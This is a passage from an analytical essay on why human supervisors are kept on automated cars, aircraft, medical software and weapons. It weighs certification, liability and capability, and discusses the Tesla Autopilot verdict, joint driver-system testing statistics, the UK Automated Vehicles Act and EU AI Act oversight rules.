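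Elish connects this pattern to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the only malfunction under the certification process is the pilot's.

But operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and its operators had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned. The manufacturer took the blame. Elish is also writing about public perceptions, not legal liability. And even if a supervisor ends up with the blame, that does not show that the maker kept a supervisor in order to shift blame.

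### Testing the idea in court

A Florida case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, shows how much legal protection a supervising driver can give a carmaker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend.

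In August 2025, a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main alleged defects were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

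The full compensation was about $130 million, but Tesla avoided roughly two-thirds of it because the driver was also at fault. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) points out that a driverless truck has no driver to share the fault. Based on this one verdict, removing the driver would triple a maker's compensation bill for the same crash.

The punitive damages show the limits of that protection. They were more than twice what Tesla saved on compensation, and the jury awarded them after hearing that Tesla had done a poor job of overseeing the drivers who were supposed to supervise the system. Marquette's analysis adds that the victims in this case were bystanders. A driver who sued after the same division of fault would collect nothing in most states, so making the driver the supervisor protects a manufacturer most against claims from that driver.

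McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone because he had a great deal of control. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla stress that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The jury found both McGee and Tesla at fault.

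Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the $243 million verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla's appeal is pending, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to reverse the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A Florida bill to limit makers' liability for such systems died in committee in March, Electrek reported.

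Tesla has since settled other cases before they reached a jury. One concerned a driver who died in 2023 when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a fire engine blocking a lane. The judge had allowed a claim that Autopilot's name and Elon Musk's statements misled customers, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The settlement is confidential, so it does not show how much blame a jury would have put on the driver.

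Tesla removed human supervisors from its own taxis in Austin in 2026, while the Florida verdict stood against it. Because the company owns and operates those taxis, it has nobody in the driver's seat to share the blame. It should have been reluctant to make this change if it kept supervisors mainly to protect itself from liability.

Some carmakers have also accepted liability for private cars. Volvo promised in 2015 to take full responsibility whenever one of its cars was driving itself, and Mercedes later said it would take responsibility for crashes that its Level 3 system caused. Volvo had not sold a Level 3 car when Hua and colleagues reviewed the market in August 2025, but Mercedes had sold one before dropping it. Liability therefore did not make it impossible to sell Level 3 cars, though it may have been one reason Mercedes kept its system to low speeds, where crashes are less likely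 to kill.

Britain may provide a better test of whether liability is the cause. *Automated Vehicles* (Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, 2020) proposed a "user-in-charge", who must be fit to take over but is not legally the driver while the system is on. Parliament adopted the idea in 2024. It takes blame away from the person without making the car easier to certify. If carmakers avoid Level 3 because they want drivers to take the blame, this law should make them more reluctant to offer it in Britain.

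### When the rules change but the machine does not

Comparing California and Texas gives mixed evidence that certification is the cause. Tesla put drivers in its taxis in California, which has stricter rules, but not in Texas, as we would expect if certification were the cause. However, Mercedes sold its Level 3 system in California and not in Texas, so easier rules were not enough to bring Mercedes to Texas.

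Tesla removed its remaining safety monitors after Texas began requiring an authorisation in May 2026. If certification strongly affected deployment, the requirement should have put some people back behind the wheel. But the new requirements were too light to show how companies would respond to a demanding test.

Carmakers made little use of the higher speeds that the United Nations began allowing for Level 3 in 2023. The certification gap may have been as wide as before, because the change removed only a legal limit. A carmaker still had to show that its car could cope at the higher speed, which is harder. The low uptake may therefore be weaker evidence against the certification explanation than it looks.

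Aurora began driverless truck deliveries in Texas in the spring of 2025, and within weeks put an observer back in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which built the trucks, had requested this because it was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora said the observer was not necessary for safety and would not drive. Texas had not changed its rules or asked for an observer, so public certification cannot explain the decision. PACCAR may have worried about its liability or reputation, or it may have wanted more proof than the state did.

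In aviation, the evidence comes from manufacturers' failed request to let one airline pilot rest during cruise. The change would save airlines money, but the request failed for lack of supporting evidence.

### Which explanation fits each field best

| Field | Best-supported reason for keeping a person | Other reasons, most important first | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Certification | Capability, demand, liability | Fairly strong |
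| Private cars | Capability in cities, cost on motorways | Certification, liability, demand | Moderate |
| Robotaxis | Capability | Certification, liability, demand | Moderate |
| Medical decision support | Certification | Liability, capability, demand | Strong on the burden of proof, weak on motive |
| Weapons | Unclear | Capability, demand and certification are all plausible | Weak |

Certification best explains why airliners still have two pilots, because a smaller crew would cost less and manufacturers have openly asked for change. Capability is a close second, since EASA's researchers found no software that could do everything a second pilot does. Pilots' unions also want to keep two people in the cockpit, but EASA based its decision on safety evidence.

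For private cars, the ranking of these causes depends on the system. Tesla's software for city streets needed a supervisor because it had known weaknesses. BMW and Mercedes dropped their approved Level 3 motorway systems because too few people would pay for them. Certification still contributed, because having to vouch for the car led manufacturers to keep these systems too limited to sell well. An internal company document comparing validation and sensor costs could change this ranking.

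Robotaxi companies would save money by removing the driver, so those that keep one probably do so because the software is not ready or they lack a permit. Waymo removed its drivers without statistical proof that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers, which suggests that its own confidence in the software mattered more than any regulator's standard. Tesla's different arrangements in California and Texas are the best evidence that permits also matter.

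In medical decision support, the law regulates software more lightly when a clinician makes the decision, so naming a human as the decision-maker almost certainly helps the software's maker. It is less certain whether makers design their software around this exemption, because they may also prefer to leave the decision, and the risk of a malpractice claim, with the doctor.

Any ranking of these causes for weapons would be close to a guess, because the Pentagon does not disclose why particular designs keep an operator. Liability is probably the least important, though, because American law makes it very hard to sue the government or its contractors over deaths in combat. A weapons maker therefore has much less need than a carmaker for an operator who can take the legal blame.

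## What would make oversight real, or show that it is not needed?

A regulator who gives credit for a human supervisor needs to know how often the supervisor misses a dangerous failure, whatever the organisation's reason for having one. The regulator can require a test and give only as much credit as the result supports. Alternatively, the maker can limit the machine to a task that never requires a person to intervene.

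### Testing the person and the machine together

A joint test evaluates a car and its driver, or software and its reviewer, as one system. The maker lists the dangerous failures its machine could have, such as not braking for a stopped car. Examiners recruit ordinary users and let them get used to the machine working well. They then stage one of these failures without warning, in a simulator or on a test track with a soft obstacle, and count how many people prevent the crash.

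Suppose 60 drivers each face one staged failure and all of them catch it. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate p that fits this result satisfies

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 5%

The maker could then claim that drivers miss no more than one failure in 20. A claim of one in 100 might be true, but the test does not support it. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take about 300 drivers without a miss.

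| Drivers tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate | How many times as often the machine may fail | Failure-free miles the machine still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 7 | 38 million |
| 60 | 5% | 20 | 14 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 2.75 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 275,000 |

The last column starts from the 275 million miles that RAND calculated for a car without a supervisor. One miss among 60 drivers would raise the highest plausible miss rate to just under 8%, and the machine could then fail only 13 times as often as a car without a supervisor, instead of 20 times. For the Volvo drivers, 28% of whom hit the obstacle, the factor would have been about 2.5.

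The trials must also be independent. Six drivers who face ten failures each do not provide 60 independent trials, because each driver will be on guard after the first. A driver who copes with a slow drift out of lane may not cope with a sudden swerve, so each kind of failure needs its own 60 drivers. If the limits on the machine's failures and the driver's misses each have 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. A regulator who wants 95% confidence in both limits together should demand 97.5% for each, which takes nearly a quarter more trials and miles.

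Testing human oversight with a few hundred volunteers costs little compared with driving tens of millions of miles, and the Volvo researchers tested 106, though *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) points out that such tests demand substantial expertise in running user studies. The tests become impractical only when a maker wants to claim that people will catch nearly every failure. An aircraft manufacturer that relied on crews to catch 9,999 failures in 10,000 would need to test 30,000 crews, which it could not do, so it would have to make the aircraft depend on them less.

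Oversight is easier to test when people review software's recommendations. Airports already test X-ray screeners by using software that adds fictional weapons to images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could similarly plant errors in software's recommendations, as long as someone removed them before anyone acted on them. These tests measure how well people notice problems during ordinary work over months, which nobody can safely do with a car in traffic.

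### Keeping supervisors as good as they were in the test

A test result applies only to supervisors who behave like those in the test. Driver monitoring can help keep drivers on the road as attentive as those tested. Koopman wants it to develop into "attention management", in which the car helps the driver stay attentive, will not steer for an inattentive driver, and stops safely if the driver does not respond. He also wants the car to enforce the limits of its operational design domain, because drivers cannot judge exactly when haze becomes fog.

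Drivers can defeat some monitors, for example by wearing sunglasses that hide their eyes. ETSC's *UNECE talks could accelerate “Level 2++” driving in Europe* notes that people can also look ahead while thinking about something else. Reminders made the Volvo drivers watch the road more, but many still crashed. A regulator should therefore still measure the miss rate, and treat monitoring as a way to keep it from rising.

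Workload needs a limit as well. Suppose one person supervises ten cars remotely, and each car needs a minute of urgent help once every ten hours. When one car needs help, there is about a 1.5% chance that the supervisor is already busy with one of the other nine, so even a supervisor who never made a mistake could not support a claimed miss rate of 1%. With three cars, the chance falls to about 0.3%. These figures assume that the cars need help independently, which would not be true if a power cut knocked out a city's traffic lights.

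After approval, the maker should keep measuring how often drivers fail to catch the system's errors. A car can record each time its driver overrules it, and engineers can simulate what would have happened otherwise. Crash reports leave out the errors that drivers caught, so combining them with these records gives an estimate of the miss rate in real use. If that rate is higher than the certified one, the regulator could lower the system's maximum speed or restrict it to easier roads. A major software update should trigger a new joint test of driver and system, since drivers may pay less attention to a better car.

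### Letting a simpler machine step in

Runtime assurance relies on a monitor to switch control to a simple fallback when the system is about to leave a safe range. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but not every decision the main software might make.

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still work. For a car approaching an obstacle, it should brake when the gap shrinks to

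v × t + v²/2a

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the rate at which they slow the car. At 72 km/h (20 metres per second), with a delay of half a second and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, this distance is about 43 metres. An engineer can check such a rule completely.

The monitor's inputs are harder to verify than its rule. If rain halves the car's grip, the car needs 77 metres to stop. If the monitor still waited until the obstacle was 43 metres away to trigger braking, the car would hit it at about 50 km/h. The monitor also needs its own way of detecting the obstacle, or it will miss whatever the main software misses.

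The best triggers are simple to detect. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses contact with its operators. A lost connection is easy to recognise, and the airfield is a reasonable fallback if the drone can reach it. No simple monitor can distinguish a school from a barracks, but a weapon could use a clock and a navigation system to break off an attack when it runs out of time or leaves its permitted area, at least until an enemy jams the navigation signal.

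Some machines have no safe fallback. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle like the one the Ford in San Antonio hit. The Cruise taxi was carrying out its fallback when it dragged a pedestrian. Even a small risk per stop adds up if the monitor is oversensitive. If it stopped the car every 1,000 miles and one stop in 10,000 killed somebody, the stops alone would cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the rate for human drivers.

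### Adding conditions in stages

A maker can begin with a task small enough to verify and then add roads, speeds and weather one step at a time. Each addition should come with a list of new hazards, a test that covers them, and a rule for when to withdraw the addition. Evidence from earlier conditions applies only partly to the new ones.

Waymo's experience with freeways shows why withdrawal matters. According to *Quick Fixes Aren't Working for AVs*, a newsletter by Koopman and the journalist Junko Yoshida, the company issued a recall in 2026 after its taxis repeatedly sped into freeway construction zones. There had been more than a dozen similar incidents. Waymo had restricted its freeway service a month earlier, but took more than two months to issue the recall and had not yet identified a remedy. By the newsletter's count, this was the third time a quick fix by Waymo had failed and led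 to a recall, after problems with flooded roads and stopped school buses.

Floods and roadworks can put a street outside a car's limits overnight. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what handles a departure from the intended environment when there is no driver. The car has to recognise such a departure, so a map of approved streets is not enough. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, expects driverless cars to keep relying on remote staff for unusual cases.

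Too strict a standard could keep vehicles that are safer than human drivers off the road. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* reports that in June 2026 the advocacy group Families for Safe Streets proposed that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full commercial deployment. Waymo's cars have had about 19 times fewer serious crashes than expected of human drivers, but only 5.6 times fewer injury crashes overall, so they would fail a tenfold test based on all injuries. Over the 271 million miles those figures cover, human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars did.

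Koopman and Widen reply that reducing total deaths is not enough. They also want cars to avoid negligent driving and not transfer risk to vulnerable people. A car that saved ten passengers and killed five more pedestrians would reduce deaths overall, but the pedestrians' families could fairly object. Staged expansion eases this conflict, because a regulator can allow the cars where the evidence is good without allowing them everywhere.

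### Making the maker answer for ordinary inattention

Liability law could give manufacturers a reason to test how well drivers supervise their cars, even if no regulator requires it. In *A Liability-Based Regulatory Framework for Vehicle Automation Technology* (2023), Koopman proposed that American states presume the manufacturer liable when nobody could reasonably expect an ordinary driver to keep the car safe, though the manufacturer could rebut this with evidence. He would also treat a failure that an ordinary supervisor cannot correct as a design defect, and he considers lapses of attention a predictable result of reliable automation.

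The victim now generally has to prove a defect, and *Driving Uncertainty*, in the Michigan Technology Law Review, considers this an unpromising route for people hurt by partly self-driving cars. Koopman gives three reasons to shift the burden of proof away from the victim: even the engineers may be unable to explain what a learned system did, the company holds the crash data, and analysing source code costs more than most claims are worth.

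Koopman and William Widen have since developed a scheme that relies less on product defects. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) would make the manufacturer liable for any driving that would be negligent in a human. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), Widen and Koopman distinguish four modes of operation: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. In supervisory mode, whether the driver shares the blame would depend on whether the driver monitoring was effective and whether the driver should reasonably have known to intervene. In the San Antonio crash, Ford's software classified a driver who was barely looking at the road as attentive. Under this scheme, Ford would have found it hard to put all the blame on him.

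Critics worry about incentives. The Cato Institute's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents* explains that ordinary negligence rules can encourage both makers and drivers to take care, and drivers might take less care if the maker usually paid. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* warns that liability regardless of care can act as a "perfection tax" on safety measures. Koopman's presumption is milder than liability regardless of care, because a maker with good records could show that its monitoring worked and that the driver was drunk or ignored clear warnings. The Cato argument also depends on courts accurately weighing the costs and benefits of a design, which Koopman doubts they can do with learned software.

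Some makers would probably charge more for Level 2 systems or withdraw them. On current evidence, drivers would lose convenience rather than safety, since the IIHS found no reduction in crashes from supervised steering. That would change if a newer system proved to prevent crashes. Congress seems unlikely to settle the liability question soon. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations* reported in May 2026 that the main House bill on self-driving cars focused on safety certification and uniform national rules, which left liability to the states.

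### Britain's user-in-charge

The British approach protects the person from prosecution instead of making it easier to sue the maker. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge, who must be fit to take over, commits no offence through how the car drives itself. The company behind the system is primarily responsible instead, according to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

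Certification here means authorisation by the government, which does not count on the user to catch failures the car doesn't flag. If the car runs a red light without asking for help, the company is responsible. The user is generally protected until the car has issued a "transition demand" and the time allowed for taking over has run out. Someone who tampers with the car to use the feature outside its authorised conditions is not protected.

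Much depends on how long the person has to take over. DWF's *Clearing the road ahead* reports that current lane-keeping rules allow ten seconds and that the Act leaves the period to later regulations. It favours a longer standard period. Drivers can need 15 seconds or more to return their full attention to the road, so a ten-second limit could make people criminally responsible before they understood the traffic around them. Joint tests of handovers would give regulators a basis for setting the period.

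The person must also prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended. They will need the car's records to do so, which raises the same data-access problem that Koopman describes for crash victims.

Delay is a more practical complaint. Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027* reported that the government had dropped its earlier aim of 2026. Permits for automated passenger services became legally available on May 15, 2026, but CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects full implementation only in the second half of 2027. Consultation on ten draft safety principles closed in September. The government's best defence is that the legal protection makes sense only once someone has checked that the cars are safe enough to justify it. Otherwise people would look away from the road in cars that still required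 their attention.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) explains that employers and other users must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act also addresses automation bias. It does not cover military systems. Cars and aircraft remain under their own laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

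These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It took effect six days before that date, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software for recruitment or credit decisions, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products (Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*).

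Most makers of stand-alone systems will certify their own compliance, and they could use a checklist to do it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers one for hiring software, which covers whether overseers are "adequately trained to recognise these risks" and who is responsible for oversight. A company could answer every question well without knowing how many unfair rejections its recruiters let through. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law does not distinguish between a recruiter who can only accept or reject the software's choice and one who works with it throughout. They favour repeated involvement because it gives a person more chances to catch a problem, though it makes the outcome harder to predict.

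Defenders can reply that a law covering so many uses cannot set one miss rate for all of them. Technical standards could set one for each use. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* predicts that methods will range from simple checklists to measurements of how well overseers perform. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) already includes an assessment of whether operators can supervise a system and intervene when necessary. Planting 60 unfair rejections among real ones would be an inexpensive way to test this, and the postponement leaves time to add the test to a standard.

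### Certifying the weapon instead of its operator

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that "meaningful human control" of weapons is the wrong goal, because an operator under fire, short of time and overloaded with information, is likely to make mistakes. She proposes "meaningful human certification" at two points instead. A senior person would certify a target as legitimate under stated conditions. Separately, the maker and the military would prove that the weapon identifies such targets better than people would in similar circumstances.

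Cummings illustrates the difficulty with two American mistakes. In 1994, fighter pilots over northern Iraq misidentified two US Army helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. A better identification system might have prevented that. In 1999, a guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had supplied the wrong coordinates. Testing the bomb would not have helped, because it hit the coordinates it was given. The certification of targets therefore needs its own checks. Cummings thinks accountability for such errors is at least clear.

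By her standard, a Tomahawk missile already qualifies against fixed, well-mapped targets, but weapons that use machine learning to find moving targets did not in 2019. She also wants to end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents, which would give them a stronger reason to test thoroughly.

The most serious problem with Cummings's proposal, which she concedes, is that engineers do not know how to show that such a weapon outperforms people. Image recognition has improved greatly since she wrote, but the testing problem remains. For now, a strict requirement would in effect ban autonomous attacks on moving targets, and it could keep a weapon that would kill fewer civilians out of use. She answers that people should keep choosing those targets until a weapon is shown to be significantly better, and that armed forces would then be obliged to use it.

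The comparison also requires a measured error rate for people, which armed forces rarely publish. If crews wrongly attacked 5% of friendly aircraft in realistic exercises, testers could show that a weapon was no worse with 60 trials without a wrongful attack, but they would need 600 to show that it was ten times better. An enemy who learned how the weapon identifies targets could change its own appearance or imitate a friendly aircraft, and the military would have to repeat the trials during the war.
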